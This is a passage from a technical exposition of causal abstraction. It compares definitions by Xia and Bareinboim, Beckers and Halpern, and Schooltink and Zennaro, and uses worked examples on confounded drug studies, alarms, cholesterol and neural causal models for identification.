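The symbol ∧ means "and", while ⊕ reverses the value before it when the value after it is 1. The background variables are independent. U_RY represents socioeconomic background and equals 1 with probability 0.5, U_A and U_B each equal 1 with probability 0.2, and U_Y equals 1 with probability 0.1.

A wealthy patient takes the first dose with probability 0.8 and, having taken it, takes the second with probability 0.8. For other patients, both probabilities are 0.2. The full course helps only the wealthy, who have better nutrition and medical care:

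| | Wealthy patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all patients | 50% | 50% |
| Take both doses | 64% | 4% |
| Recover after both doses | 90% | 10% |
| Recover after one dose or none | 10% | 10% |

Suppose the researchers decide that wealth is irrelevant and omit R. They group A and B into a single treatment variable X, which equals 1 if the patient takes both doses and 0 otherwise. This merges three joint values of (A, B) into X = 0. They leave Y unchanged.

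They then propose a high-level model in which X equals 1 with probability 0.34. The patient recovers with probability 29/34 (about 0.853) if X = 1 and with probability 0.1 if X = 0. Separate, independent background variables determine the treatment and the recovery.

| Quantity | Low-level model | High-level model |
|---|---|---|
| P(X = 0, Y = 0) | 0.594 | 0.594 |
| P(X = 0, Y = 1) | 0.066 | 0.066 |
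| P(X = 1, Y = 0) | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| P(X = 1, Y = 1) | 0.290 | 0.290 |
| P(Y = 1 given X = 1) | 0.853 | 0.853 |
| P(Y_{X=0} = 1) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| P(Y_{X=1} = 1) | 0.5 | 0.853 |

The high-level model reproduces all four joint probabilities, so it is L1-tau consistent. It is not L2-tau consistent, because it predicts that 85.3% of patients would recover if everyone took both doses, when only half would.

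The error comes from omitting wealth, which is a confounder. Patients from a wealthy background are more likely to take both doses and more likely to recover when they do. They make up 94% of those who take both doses but half of the population. If everyone took both doses, the recovery rate would be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The high-level model has no common cause of X and Y, so it treats the whole correlation between them as an effect of the drug. It therefore overestimates the benefit of the full course, at about 75 percentage points instead of 40.

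The model's only L2 error is in the last row of the table. It gives the correct value of P(Y_{X=0} = 1) because patients who do not complete the course recover at the same rate whatever their background. It also correctly implies that setting Y would not change X.

A model without R can still get the answer right. If socioeconomic background remains as a background variable that influences both X and Y, the high-level model gives 0.5 and can match the low-level model at all three causal layers. Its causal diagram has a two-headed edge between X and Y. Both high-level models fit the observational data on X and Y perfectly, so these data cannot show which one is right. (A later section explains how a researcher can recover the value 0.5 from data.)

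### An alarm that matches L2 and fails at L3

A model can also predict every experiment correctly and still be wrong about counterfactuals. In another example from Xia and Bareinboim, earthquakes (E) and smoke (S) each occur with probability one half. An alarm (A) is meant to ring if either occurs, but a fair coin flip decides whether it does the opposite. The high-level variable D records whether either disaster occurs, which has probability 0.75.

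Xia and Bareinboim consider three high-level models of this system. They differ in how the alarm works:

| How the alarm works | P(A = 1) after setting D to 0 or to 1 | Probability that an alarm heard in a disaster would have rung without one |
|---|---|---|
| One coin decides whether it responds correctly or in reverse | 0.5 | 0 |
| One coin decides whether it rings in a disaster, another whether it rings otherwise | 0.5 | 0.5 |
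| One coin decides whether it rings, regardless of D | 0.5 | 1 |

All three models are L2-tau consistent, but only the first is L3-tau consistent. In the low-level model, an alarm that rings during a disaster is responding correctly, so it would have been silent without the disaster. The third model has no causal link between disasters and the alarm, yet its answers to all translatable questions about experiments are correct.

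### The abstract causal hierarchy theorem

Such gaps are typical, since the causal hierarchy theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues shows that a lower causal layer almost never determines a higher one. Xia and Bareinboim extend this theorem to pairs of models related by tau. In their terms, a causal layer tau-collapses to a lower one, relative to a low-level model, if every high-level model consistent with that low-level model on the lower layer is also consistent with it on the higher layer. Their abstract causal hierarchy theorem states that, among low-level models that satisfy the abstract invariance condition, those with any such collapse form a set of measure zero.

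The proof reduces the claim to the original theorem. If a low-level model satisfies the condition, some high-level model N matches it at all three causal layers. Another high-level model is Li-tau consistent with the low-level model exactly when it agrees with N on causal layer i, so a tau-collapse for the low-level model is the same as an ordinary collapse for N. Every high-level model matches some low-level model in this way, and by the original theorem, ordinary collapses have measure zero. Xia and Bareinboim measure the set of low-level models through these high-level counterparts.

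As in the original theorem, exceptions exist, but a model drawn at random has probability 0 of being one. Suppose the alarm rings exactly when there is a disaster (D = 1). Any high-level model that matches this system at L2 must have an alarm that always rings when D = 1 and never when D = 0. That determines every counterfactual, so L3 collapses to L2. If the alarm instead reverses its response with any probability strictly between 0 and 1, L3 no longer collapses to L2, because models that match at L2 can then imply different answers about which alarms would have rung even without a disaster.

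The theorem does not give the size of the disagreement. If the alarm errs 1% of the time, models that match it at L2 can differ by at most about one percentage point on the counterfactual in the table above. If it errs half the time, their values for that counterfactual can be anywhere from 0 to 1. A system with almost no randomness may therefore be close enough to an exception for practical purposes.

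Xia and Bareinboim also state the theorem informally, saying that a high-level model that matches a lower causal layer will almost never match a higher one. This is stronger than what they prove, which is that matching the lower layer does not guarantee a match on the higher one. Some models, such as the first alarm model, match both. To tell which models do, a researcher needs causal assumptions, such as a C-DAG, as well as data.

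### How the definition relates to earlier ones

The exact transformations of Rubenstein and colleagues compare the distributions that interventions produce (L2), so they do not constrain counterfactuals. All three alarm models pass this test. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, by Englberger and Dhami, also includes a definition that requires only the two models' interventional distributions to match.

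Exact transformations also let the modeller choose which high-level intervention corresponds to each low-level one. Beckers and Halpern show how this can fail using two models over the same variables, X₁ and X₂. X₂ copies X₁ in the first model and is unrelated to it in the second. The only allowed intervention in the first model sets X₁, and the only one in the second sets both variables to the same value. If the modeller pairs these interventions, each model counts as a transformation of the other, even though X₁ affects X₂ only in the first. Xia and Bareinboim avoid this problem by having tau alone determine how interventions translate.

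Their strictest criterion, L3-tau consistency, is close to what Beckers and Halpern call a constructive tau-abstraction. There too, tau consists of one function per cluster, and every high-level intervention must have a low-level counterpart. In addition, a function τ_U must map each background state of the low-level model to one of the high-level model, so that for every translatable intervention x and every background state u

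τ(M_L(u, x)) = M_H(τ_U(u), τ(x))

Here M_L(u, x) stands for the values of all low-level variables at state u after intervention x, and M_H is defined in the same way for the high-level model. Intervening in the low-level model and then applying τ must give the same result as translating first and then intervening in the high-level model. The function τ_U must also map onto every high-level background state.

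Xia and Bareinboim prove that a high-level model is L3-tau consistent with a low-level one if and only if one can replace each model with another that has the same L3 probabilities, so that the new pair is a constructive tau-abstraction. The replacement is necessary because Beckers and Halpern's definition refers to individual background states, while L3-tau consistency refers only to probabilities. The two can come apart in two ways:

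- **The low-level model has an impossible state.** Add to the alarm system a background state of probability 0 in which the alarm responds to earthquakes but not to smoke. In that state, two values that tau merges have different effects, so no high-level state can correspond to it. The constructive abstraction fails, although no probability has changed.
- **The high-level model has too many states.** Suppose the low-level model contains one coin flip, and the high-level model produces the same coin flip from a random number between 0 and 1. Two low-level states cannot cover infinitely many high-level ones, so τ_U cannot exist. All counterfactual probabilities still agree.

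L3-tau consistency is therefore slightly weaker. Nobody observes the background variables, so Xia and Bareinboim regard the two notions as equivalent in practice.

Both notions exclude some useful coarse descriptions, because each low-level variable can contribute to only one high-level variable. For example, Beckers and Halpern consider an object with mass m, velocity v and height h, described by its kinetic energy, ½mv², and its potential energy, 9.81mh. Mass contributes to both energies, so no division of the variables into separate clusters produces them. Beckers and Halpern's more general notion of tau-abstraction covers this case, provided that every nonempty low-level intervention sets all three variables.

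### Should a definition cover one query or all of them?

Under a definition that compares whole models, a single mismatch disqualifies the high-level model. Xia and Bareinboim argue that this is often too strict. Someone who only wants to predict the results of experiments on the alarm can use any of the three models in the table. A hospital that wants to forecast recoveries while patients go on choosing their treatment as before can use the two-variable drug model, without wealth or the separate doses.

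A separate definition for each query also suits researchers who have data on only some of the low-level model's distributions. They can fit a high-level model to those distributions and then ask which other queries it is guaranteed to answer correctly. A definition that requires a match on everything doesn't cover models that answer only some queries correctly.

A model that is right about one query may be wrong about the next. The drug model passes every observational test and correctly predicts recovery without the full course. A user who had checked this might well trust its incorrect prediction for the full course, the one that matters for deciding whether to give the drug. Inspecting the high-level model alone would not reveal the error, because Q-tau consistency is a relation between two models.

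Beckers and Halpern's objection that exact transformations are too permissive also applies here, because matching a handful of queries puts few constraints on the rest of the model. In an extreme case, the third alarm model matches every query in L2 but still has the wrong causal diagram.

The two positions are compatible as long as anyone who calls a model an abstraction also names the queries for which the claim holds. In the drug study, it is true and useful to say that the high-level model matches at L1. Calling it "an abstraction of the study" without that qualification would invite readers to use it for decisions about treatment. Any query not named needs a separate check or a proof that its answer follows from the queries that do match.

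## When merged values have different effects

Xia and Bareinboim turn the example of total cholesterol into a small SCM to show that merging values can make a matching high-level model impossible. All the variables are yes-or-no. X is a poor diet, HDL and LDL record whether each kind of cholesterol is high, and Y is heart disease:

- HDL = X ⊕ U₁
- LDL = X ⊕ U₂
- Y = (LDL ∧ ¬HDL) ⊕ U_Y

The symbol ⊕ means the same as in the two-dose drug model, and ¬ means "not". X is a fair coin flip, and U₁, U₂ and U_Y each equal 1 with probability 0.1. Heart disease is therefore likely only when LDL is high and HDL is low.

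Suppose a data scientist groups HDL and LDL and keeps only their total, TC = HDL + LDL. Setting HDL to 0 and LDL to 1 causes heart disease (Y = 1) with probability 0.9, while setting HDL to 1 and LDL to 0 causes it with probability 0.1. Both interventions translate to setting TC to 1. A high-level model has only one value for P(Y_{TC=1} = 1), so it cannot match both probabilities, whatever its functions are.

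The best compromise is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.4 in each case. *Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions* (Schooltink and Zennaro, 2024) defines abstraction error as the largest distance between the two models' predictions. If distance means the difference in probability, no model of total cholesterol can have an error below 0.4.

Observational data on X, TC and Y do not reveal this. Among people with TC = 1, half have each combination, so half have heart disease. A model with the graph X → TC → Y and a risk of 0.5 at TC = 1 reproduces every observational probability and correctly predicts every experiment on diet, failing only when someone sets TC to 1.

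Unlike the sum, the difference Z = LDL − HDL merges only values that have the same effect on Y. It merges "both low" with "both high", and in both cases Y = U_Y. The high-level function for Y gives 1 − U_Y if Z = 1 and U_Y otherwise. One could also merge Z = −1 with Z = 0, since Y = U_Y there too. Xia and Bareinboim's model is deliberately simple, and they warn that continuous cholesterol levels would need a more careful choice.

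### The abstract invariance condition

The difference works because merged values have the same effects, and Xia and Bareinboim make this requirement precise. For a cluster C, let f_C be the function that computes its joint value from the other clusters and the background variables. The abstract invariance condition (AIC) holds if, for every cluster C, every background state u, and any two settings v₁ and v₂ of the other clusters with τ(v₁) = τ(v₂),

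τ_C(f_C(v₁, u)) = τ_C(f_C(v₂, u))

Here τ_C is the part of τ that applies to C. If two values are merged, replacing one with the other may change C, but only to a value that τ_C merges with C's original value. Total cholesterol violates this condition at every background state, because one of its two merged values gives Y = 1 − U_Y and the other gives Y = U_Y.

The published definition uses the functions of the individual variables instead of f_C. Read literally, it would exclude the two-dose drug model from the previous section, in which wealth affects both doses and the first dose affects the second. But that model does have a matching high-level model, which Xia and Bareinboim construct by first substituting out wealth and the first dose, as f_C does here.

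Because τ_C appears on both sides, whether a variable's values can be safely merged depends on how the values of downstream variables are merged. In an example from Schooltink and Zennaro, X is 1 or 2, Z is any odd number, and Y = X × Z. If Y keeps its exact value, no two values of Z can be merged. If Y is reduced to whether it is odd or even, all values of Z can be merged, because Y is odd exactly when X = 1.

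### Why the condition is necessary

Xia and Bareinboim prove that an L3-tau consistent high-level model exists if and only if some low-level model with the same L3 probabilities as the original satisfies the AIC.

To see why such a model needs the condition, suppose that tau merges the interventions x₁ and x₂ into x, but that they sometimes lead to different high-level outcomes. Then P(Y_{x₁} = y, Y_{x₂} = y′) is positive for some y ≠ y′. Its translation is P(Y_x = y, Y_x = y′), which is 0 in every SCM because a variable cannot have two values under one intervention at one background state, so no high-level model can match this query.

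An L3-tau consistent model can therefore exist only if all violations of the AIC occur at background states with total probability 0. Changing the functions at those states gives a low-level model that satisfies the AIC and has the same probabilities as the original. This is why the theorem is stated for "some low-level model" rather than the original.

### Building the high-level model

When the AIC holds, Xia and Bareinboim give an algorithm that constructs the high-level model from the low-level one:

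1. Keep the background variables and their distribution.
2. Create one high-level variable for each cluster, with one value for each set of merged values.
3. To compute a high-level variable, choose any low-level values that tau maps to the given values of its parents. Apply the low-level functions to them, then apply tau to the result.

The AIC guarantees that the choice in step 3 makes no difference, so at each background state the new model responds to every translatable intervention as the old one does. The new model is therefore L3-tau consistent.

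In the two-dose drug model, X = 1 if a patient takes both doses. Recovery depends on the doses only through whether the patient took both, so the three incomplete courses are interchangeable and the AIC holds. The algorithm gives

- X = 1 exactly when U_RY ⊕ U_A = 1 and (U_RY ∧ (U_RY ⊕ U_A)) ⊕ U_B = 1
- Y = (X ∧ U_RY) ⊕ U_Y

Socioeconomic background, U_RY, appears in both functions, so this model correctly predicts a recovery rate of 0.5 if everyone takes both doses.

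The algorithm requires the complete low-level model, which researchers almost never have. They also cannot check the AIC directly, because it concerns functions and background states that nobody observes. Xia and Bareinboim prove that, without further information, merging no values is the only choice guaranteed to satisfy the AIC.

Knowledge of symmetries can supply the missing information. If rotating a photograph of an animal never changes the label people give it, all rotations of the photograph can share one high-level value. But rotation must also leave everything else the photograph affects in the model unchanged. If the model includes whether someone turns the photograph the right way up, the rotations can't all share a value.

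### What each causal layer requires

The AIC is the right condition for matching all of L3. A researcher who needs only L1 or L2 can merge more values:

| Causal layer to match | What merged values must share | Is this sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Nothing | Yes |
| L2 | The same distribution of high-level outcomes under intervention | Yes, if no two clusters share an unobserved cause; otherwise not always |
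| L3 | The same high-level outcome at every background state, except on a set of probability 0 | Yes |

**L1.** Applying tau to the low-level variables gives a joint distribution over the high-level ones, and there is always an SCM that produces this distribution. For example, one background variable can be a list of values drawn from the distribution, and each high-level variable can copy its own entry. The causal structure of this SCM may be entirely wrong, because L1 only requires the observational distribution to match.

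Xia and Bareinboim also discuss a stricter observational condition, under which merged values must imply the same conditional probabilities for the high-level variables. This ensures that the merged value predicts the other high-level variables as well as the exact value does. Total cholesterol fails the condition because 90% of people with high LDL and low HDL have heart disease, compared with 10% of those with the opposite combination. As shown above, total cholesterol still has an L1-tau consistent model, so the condition is not necessary for L1.

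The condition can also help with L2. Xia and Bareinboim trace it to work by Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt on causes with very many possible values, such as images. Those three proved that if two images imply the same probabilities for an outcome, they almost always have the same effect on it, even if the image and the outcome share an unobserved cause. So observational data can suggest which images to merge before anyone runs an experiment.

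At the interventional level (L2), merged interventions must produce the same distribution of high-level outcomes, because they translate to the same high-level query. They need not have the same effect on each individual.

Suppose a drug comes in three versions, X = 0, 1 or 2, and each patient receives one independently of a hidden trait u, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Recovery is Y = X ⊕ u for versions 0 and 1, and Y = 1 for version 2. Version 0 therefore cures patients with u = 1, version 1 cures those with u = 0, and version 2 cures everyone.

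Versions 0 and 1 each have a recovery rate of one half. A high-level model can merge them into one treatment that cures each patient with probability one half, and it will match every observational and interventional query. At L3, however, merging them is impossible:

P(Y_{X=0} = 1, Y_{X=1} = 0) = P(u = 1) = 0.5

Half of the patients would recover with version 0 but not with version 1. In the high-level model the two versions are the same treatment, so the translated query is the probability that a patient both recovers and does not recover under it, which is 0 in any SCM.

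Equal average effects are not always enough for L2 either. Suppose only versions 0 and 1 exist, and doctors can see the hidden trait and always prescribe the version that works. The treatment is then W = 1 − u, and recovery is Y = W ⊕ u as before. Every patient recovers, so P(Y = 1) = 1. Giving everyone the same version would cure only half of them, whichever version it was:

P(Y_{W=0} = 1) = P(Y_{W=1} = 1) = 0.5

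The two versions have equal effects, but merging them leaves the treatment with a single value, w. In any SCM, setting a variable to the value it would have had anyway changes nothing else. The high-level model must therefore have P(Y_w = 1) = P(Y = 1) = 1, but L2-tau consistency requires P(Y_w = 1) = 0.5, so no high-level model can match both queries.

This failure can also occur when the high-level treatment has more than one value. Suppose a random tenth of patients receive version 2, which cures everyone, and doctors give each of the others whichever of versions 0 and 1 works for them. Then 90% of all patients receive the merged treatment and recover. In the high-level model, these patients would also recover if everyone received the merged treatment, so the recovery rate under that intervention must be at least 0.9, but the true rate is 0.5 whether everyone receives version 0 or everyone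 receives version 1.

In general, a high-level model must satisfy

P(Y_w = y) ≥ P(W = w, Y = y)

for every treatment value w and outcome y. With a single treatment and a single later outcome, this inequality and equal effects are together sufficient for L2. The patients who received treatment w fix part of the distribution of Y_w, and the model can assign the remaining probability to patients who received something else.

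The inequality holds automatically if the treatment and the outcome share no unobserved cause, where "unobserved" includes any variable that the high-level model omits. More generally, if no two clusters share such a cause, equal effects are sufficient for any number of clusters. The probabilities for each cluster then depend only on the merged values of its parents, so the high-level model can use those probabilities and give each variable its own independent background randomness.

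Xia and Bareinboim propose an interventional version of the AIC that is the same as the equal-effects condition for L2. They also give a version for any chosen set of queries, which requires each query to have the same value whichever of the merged interventions is used. They state that this second version holds if and only if some high-level model matches all the chosen queries.

The example of the perfectly matched patients contradicts one direction of that statement. The queries P(Y = 1) and P(Y_w = 1) pass the test, with values of 1 and 0.5, but no SCM over the merged variables can produce both values. Passing the test is therefore necessary for a match but not sufficient.

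If a merging doesn't meet the condition for the causal layer they need, researchers can merge fewer values, as Xia and Bareinboim recommend. Alternatively, they can use the kind of models developed in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025), which tolerate violations of the AIC.

### Does a valid coarse graph guarantee a valid coarse model?

The C-DAG of the cholesterol model is X → {HDL, LDL} → Y. The grouping is admissible, so the graph is valid. Anand and colleagues' results then imply that some SCM over these clusters matches the fine model at all three causal layers if the cluster records HDL and LDL separately. If it records only their total, no model matches even at L2. A C-DAG specifies which variables are grouped but not which of their values are merged, so a valid C-DAG does not guarantee that a model with merged values can match the fine model.

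Even without merging, many SCMs have the same C-DAG, and most of them give probabilities that differ from the fine model's. Schooltink and Zennaro therefore distinguish two kinds of consistency. Graphical consistency means that the equalities and inequalities implied by the coarse graph, such as P(y | do(x)) = P(y | x), also hold in the fine model. Functional consistency means that the coarse and fine models give the same probabilities.

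For functional consistency they use alpha-abstractions, which Rischel introduced in 2020. An alpha-abstraction has three parts:

- a set of relevant low-level variables;
- a map that assigns each relevant variable to a high-level variable;
- for each high-level variable, a map from the joint values of its low-level variables to its own values.

An abstraction is L2-consistent if intervening on the low-level model and then translating the result gives the same distribution as translating the intervention and applying it to the high-level model.

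Schooltink and Zennaro prove that if an alpha-abstraction is L2-consistent, uses every low-level variable and merges no values, the graph of its high-level model is the C-DAG for its grouping of the variables. They also prove that, conversely, every C-DAG is the graph of such an abstraction.

The proof of the first part shows that experiments reveal each edge. If a member of one cluster directly affects a member of another, intervening on the first cluster changes the second even when all other clusters are held fixed. A consistent high-level model must reproduce this change, so it must have an arrow from the first cluster to the second. To detect a two-headed edge between clusters joined by an arrow, one holds the other clusters fixed and compares the second cluster's distribution when the first is observed with its distribution when the first is set to the same value. Any difference must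 come from an unobserved common cause.

#### Why the maps must be one-to-one

The correspondence requires each map between values to be one-to-one, because merging values can hide a difference between two distributions. In the example where Y = X × Z, suppose the high-level model records only whether Y is odd or even. The model is L2-consistent, but Z does not affect whether Y is odd or even, so the model needs no arrow from Z to Y. The C-DAG still has that arrow because Z affects the exact product. Someone using the high-level graph would wrongly conclude that Z has no effect on Y in the fine model.

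A valid merged model can have fewer edges than the C-DAG, and some valid C-DAGs have no valid merged model. Schooltink and Zennaro note that one-to-one maps guarantee the correspondence but are not necessary for it, since values can sometimes be merged without removing any edges.

They also assume faithfulness, which means that variables are independent only when the graph implies it. This assumption fails if patients receive version 0 or 1 of the drug at random, because recovery is then independent of the version even though the version determines who recovers. A high-level model that keeps both versions separate but has no arrow from treatment to recovery is L2-consistent, even though the C-DAG has that arrow.

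Schooltink and Zennaro extend the correspondence to a second function-based definition, the constructive tau-abstractions of Beckers and Halpern. They show that these use the same kinds of maps as alpha-abstractions and call the two equivalent whenever every joint value of the low-level variables can arise from some background state.

This equivalence cannot extend to counterfactuals, because the consistency conditions cover only observational (L1) and interventional (L2) quantities. In the earthquake and smoke example, the high-level model in which the alarm rings at random, regardless of disasters, is L2-consistent. It is not a constructive tau-abstraction, because that requires the low-level and high-level models to agree at every background state.

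### Partial cluster DAGs

A C-DAG must place every variable in some cluster, which can be a problem when researchers want to leave one out. In an example from Schooltink and Zennaro, smoking and air pollution both cause tar deposits in the lungs, which cause lung cancer and shortness of breath. Nobody can measure the tar. A researcher wants to intervene on each cause separately and predict each outcome separately, but tar has to go somewhere:

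- If it shares a cluster with smoking or with pollution, the researcher can no longer intervene on that cause alone.
- If it shares a cluster with lung cancer, the graph has an arrow from that cluster to shortness of breath. Grouping it with shortness of breath produces an arrow in the other direction.

Schooltink and Zennaro therefore define partial cluster DAGs, which can omit variables. Their edges follow three rules:

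1. There is an arrow from one cluster to another if a directed path connects a member of the first to a member of the second and passes only through omitted variables, or through none.
2. There is a two-headed edge between two clusters if an unobserved common cause reaches members of both, either directly or through omitted variables only.
3. There is also a two-headed edge if an omitted variable affects members of both clusters, either directly or through other omitted variables only.

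As with C-DAGs, the resulting graph must have no cycles. The rules amount to a latent projection that removes the omitted variables, followed by ordinary grouping.

Omitting tar gives four arrows, one from each cause to each outcome. The third rule adds a two-headed edge between lung cancer and shortness of breath. These outcomes are still correlated once smoking and pollution are known, because people with the same exposure can have different amounts of tar. Without the edge, the graph would imply that the outcomes are independent given smoking and pollution.

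Every partial cluster DAG is the graph of some high-level model that matches the fine model at L2. The construction substitutes the functions of the omitted variables into the functions of the variables they affect. Conversely, again assuming faithfulness, the graph of any L2-consistent alpha-abstraction that merges no values is a partial cluster DAG.

Englberger and Dhami obtain a related result for their coarse graphs, which can also omit variables. To compare two graphs with unobserved common causes, they add those causes as nodes, coarsen the enlarged graph, and hide the added nodes. The fine causal model then provides a causal model over the coarse graph.

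Schooltink and Zennaro suggest that the partial cluster DAG can still describe the structure of a high-level model that merges values, although some edges may be unnecessary. In the example with odd and even products, a researcher who knows that Z cannot affect whether the product is odd can delete the arrow from Z to Y before running the ID algorithm.

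## Learning a high-level answer from data

The construction in the previous section starts from the complete low-level model, but researchers usually have only a C-DAG and data on the low-level variables. They can translate the data with tau and fit a high-level SCM to the result. However, by the abstract causal hierarchy theorem, even a perfect fit to observational data does not guarantee correct predictions about experiments. Xia and Bareinboim therefore define when the data and the C-DAG together are enough to answer a high-level query.

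### When every fitting model agrees

Let Q be a translatable low-level query, and let Z be the low-level distributions for which there are data. These may be observational, experimental or both. Consider all pairs of a low-level model M_L and a high-level model M_H that meet three conditions:

- Grouping the variables of M_L gives the C-DAG.
- The causal diagram of M_H is the same C-DAG.
- M_H matches M_L, through tau, on every distribution in Z.

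Q is tau-identifiable from Z and the C-DAG if M_H is Q-tau consistent with M_L in every such pair.

The definition covers all low-level models because nobody knows which one is true. If Q is tau-identifiable, a researcher can fit any high-level SCM with the right diagram and read the answer from it, even if its functions are very different from the real mechanisms. Otherwise, for some low-level model, a perfectly fitted high-level SCM gives the wrong answer.

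Checking all pairs of models directly is impossible, but the duality theorem of Xia and Bareinboim makes it unnecessary. Q is τ-identifiable from Z and the C-DAG if and only if its translation τ(Q) is identifiable in the ordinary sense from the translated data and the same graph. Checking ordinary identifiability only requires comparing high-level models with one another.

First suppose τ(Q) is identifiable. If the true low-level model satisfies the AIC, some high-level model N matches it at all three causal layers, so N fits the translated data and gives the right value for Q. Because τ(Q) is identifiable, every other high-level model that fits the data gives the same value. Conversely, suppose two high-level models fit the same data but give different values for τ(Q). One can expand the first into a low-level model that it matches at every causal layer. The second also fits the data from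 this low-level model but gives the wrong value for Q.

Existing algorithms therefore work without modification. A researcher translates each record with tau and then runs the ID algorithm, or CTFID for a counterfactual, on the C-DAG. Anand and colleagues had already justified this procedure for clusters that keep every value. The duality theorem extends the justification to clusters that merge values, if the AIC holds.

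The procedure does not detect when the AIC fails. In the cholesterol model, the effect of setting total cholesterol to 1 is identifiable at the high level, so the procedure would return a risk of 0.5, which is wrong for both of the merged values.

### The drug study with and without wealth

Suppose the researchers in the two-dose drug study again omit wealth and keep only X, the full course, and Y, recovery. Wealth affects both, so the C-DAG has an arrow from X to Y and a two-headed edge between them. Xia and Bareinboim give two high-level models that have this graph and reproduce all four joint probabilities of X and Y:

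| Recovery rate | First model | Second model | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| If everyone takes the full course | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.5 |
| If no one does | 0.356 | 0.356 | 0.1 |

In both models, a hidden factor makes 34% of patients take the full course, and these patients recover with probability 0.853 whatever treatment they get. The other 66% recover with probability 0.1 without the full course. If they had to take it, all of them would recover in the first model and none in the second. The overall recovery rate if everyone had to take the full course is therefore 0.66 + 0.34 × 0.853 = 0.95 in the first model and 0.34 × 0.853 = 0.29 in the second. A researcher using the first model would conclude that the drug is extremely effective, and one using the second would conclude that it does harm.

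A larger sample would not show which model is right, because the models differ only in what the full course would do for patients who did not take it. In the data, 29% of patients took the full course and recovered, while 5% took it and did not recover. The recovery rate if every patient took the full course could therefore be anything from 0.29 to 0.95, and the two models give the ends of this range.

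Now suppose the researchers keep wealth, R, as a cluster of its own and still merge the two doses. The C-DAG is R → X → Y, with a two-headed edge between R and Y. Back-door adjustment for R identifies the effect:

P(Y_{X=1} = 1) = Σ_r P(Y = 1 | r, X = 1) P(r)

The recovery rate is 90% for the wealthy half of the patients and 10% for the rest, so the formula gives 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5, which is the true value. Every high-level model that fits the three-variable data and the graph gives this answer.

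Xia and Bareinboim also give an algorithm for choosing clusters. It starts from the finest acceptable grouping and repeatedly drops a variable or merges two clusters, as long as every query of interest can still be expressed in the high-level model and remains identifiable from the graph. In the drug study, the algorithm would merge the doses and keep wealth. But it needs the causal diagram over the low-level variables, which researchers who rely on a C-DAG often don't have.

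### Neural causal models and the max-min test

A formula from the ID algorithm can be hard to evaluate when a variable is an image. Xia and Bareinboim instead fit a neural causal model (NCM), a kind of SCM that Xia, Lee, Bengio and Bareinboim introduced in 2021. An NCM has one neural network for each variable, whose inputs are the variable's parents in the graph and random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Networks share a random input if two-headed edges connect their variables. The graph thus limits what each network can depend on, and training sets the network's weights.

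Fitting one NCM is not enough, because the fitted model could be either of the two drug models above. The algorithm therefore fits two:

1. Translate the data with tau.
2. Build an NCM over the high-level variables that follows the C-DAG.
3. Train one copy to fit the data while making τ(Q) as large as possible.
4. Train another copy to fit the data while making τ(Q) as small as possible.
5. If the two copies give the same value, return it. Otherwise, report failure.

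With ideal training, the two copies would give 0.95 and 0.29 if wealth were left out, so the algorithm would report failure. If wealth were included, both would give 0.5. The algorithm is sound and complete by the duality theorem and an earlier proof by Xia, Pan and Bareinboim that NCMs identify exactly the same queries as SCMs in general. When it succeeds, it also produces a model that can generate new samples from the distribution in question.

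These guarantees assume perfect training, a correct C-DAG and the AIC. In practice, each copy is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to produce data that a second network cannot tell from real data. A small term in the generator's training objective pushes the query up or down. The two copies never agree exactly, so the researcher must decide how small a gap counts as agreement. Weak training can make an unidentifiable query look identifiable if the copies fail to reach the true extremes, or cause the opposite error if they fit the data poorly.

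### The nutrition study

Xia and Bareinboim tested the algorithm on simulated data about restaurant customers. The variables are the restaurant (one of 32), the dish (one of 32), grams of carbohydrate, fat and protein, and body mass index (BMI). A hidden factor influences both the choice of restaurant and BMI. The query is the probability that a customer would be overweight (a BMI of at least 25) if made to eat an unhealthy dish.

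The experiment compared three approaches. The first trained an NCM on the raw variables and the full causal diagram, and the second did the same after rescaling the numbers. The third omitted the restaurant and reduced everything else to three yes-or-no variables: whether the dish is unhealthy, whether it has at least 1,080 calories, and whether the customer is overweight. All three can identify the effect in theory. The first two can use back-door adjustment for the restaurant, while the third has to rely on front-door adjustment through calories.

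The identification test used 10,000 samples and ran ten trials with four reruns each. The gap between the maximizing and minimizing copies closed quickly in the coarse model and stayed open in the other two. The estimation test varied the sample size from 1,000 to 100,000, with ten trials per setting. The coarse model had a much lower average error and needed three networks, while the others needed six.

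The simulation suits the coarse model unusually well. Every simulated meal has either 864 to 972 calories or 1,080 to 1,188, and a customer is overweight exactly when the meal is in the higher range, except for a random 10% of customers, for whom the outcome is reversed. Splitting meals at 1,080 calories therefore loses no information relevant to the query. An unhealthy dish falls in the higher range 90% of the time, so the true answer is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

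The hidden factor can shift a customer's BMI by three points, but it never moves anyone across the threshold of 25. The raw share of overweight customers among those who order unhealthy dishes is therefore also 0.82, and an estimate that ignored confounding would have been just as accurate. The identification test was still valid, because the graph allows for confounding and the two copies had to agree despite it. The study shows that training is much easier with a correct merging, but it does not test whether a researcher could find one.

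### Why only one-to-one maps are safe without further knowledge

Usually nobody specifies which of a cluster's values to merge. For a cluster of three yes-or-no variables, a researcher can list all eight joint values and decide which to merge. An image of 128 × 128 pixels with 256 shades each has 256^16,384 possible values, which is too many to list, so a neural network would have to learn which to merge.

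Proposition 5 of Xia and Bareinboim, mentioned in the previous section, limits what such a network can safely do, because it shows that only a one-to-one map is guaranteed to satisfy the AIC when the low-level functions are unknown. For any map that merges two values, the proof constructs an SCM in which some other cluster responds differently to them.

Suppose, for example, that BMI depends on protein alone, through B = P + U_B. Twenty grams of protein and twenty grams of carbohydrate both contain 80 calories but lead to BMIs that differ by 20. The example is deliberately extreme, but a researcher who doesn't know the function for BMI can't rule out a milder version.

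A one-to-one map cannot reduce the number of values, but it can rearrange them into a form that is easier to learn from. Xia and Bareinboim use this in the representational NCM, which they train in two stages. First, an encoder network τ̂ turns each cluster's value into a list of numbers, while a decoder network tries to recover the original. The training loss for a value v is

‖decoder(τ̂(v)) − v‖² + λ L(v)

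The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. If reconstruction is perfect, no two values share a representation, so the map is one-to-one. The second term, weighted by λ, is optional and can encourage other useful properties. In the second stage, an ordinary NCM learns the causal relationships among the representations. The decoder then turns the NCM's outputs back into images.

### Coloured digits and the three causal layers

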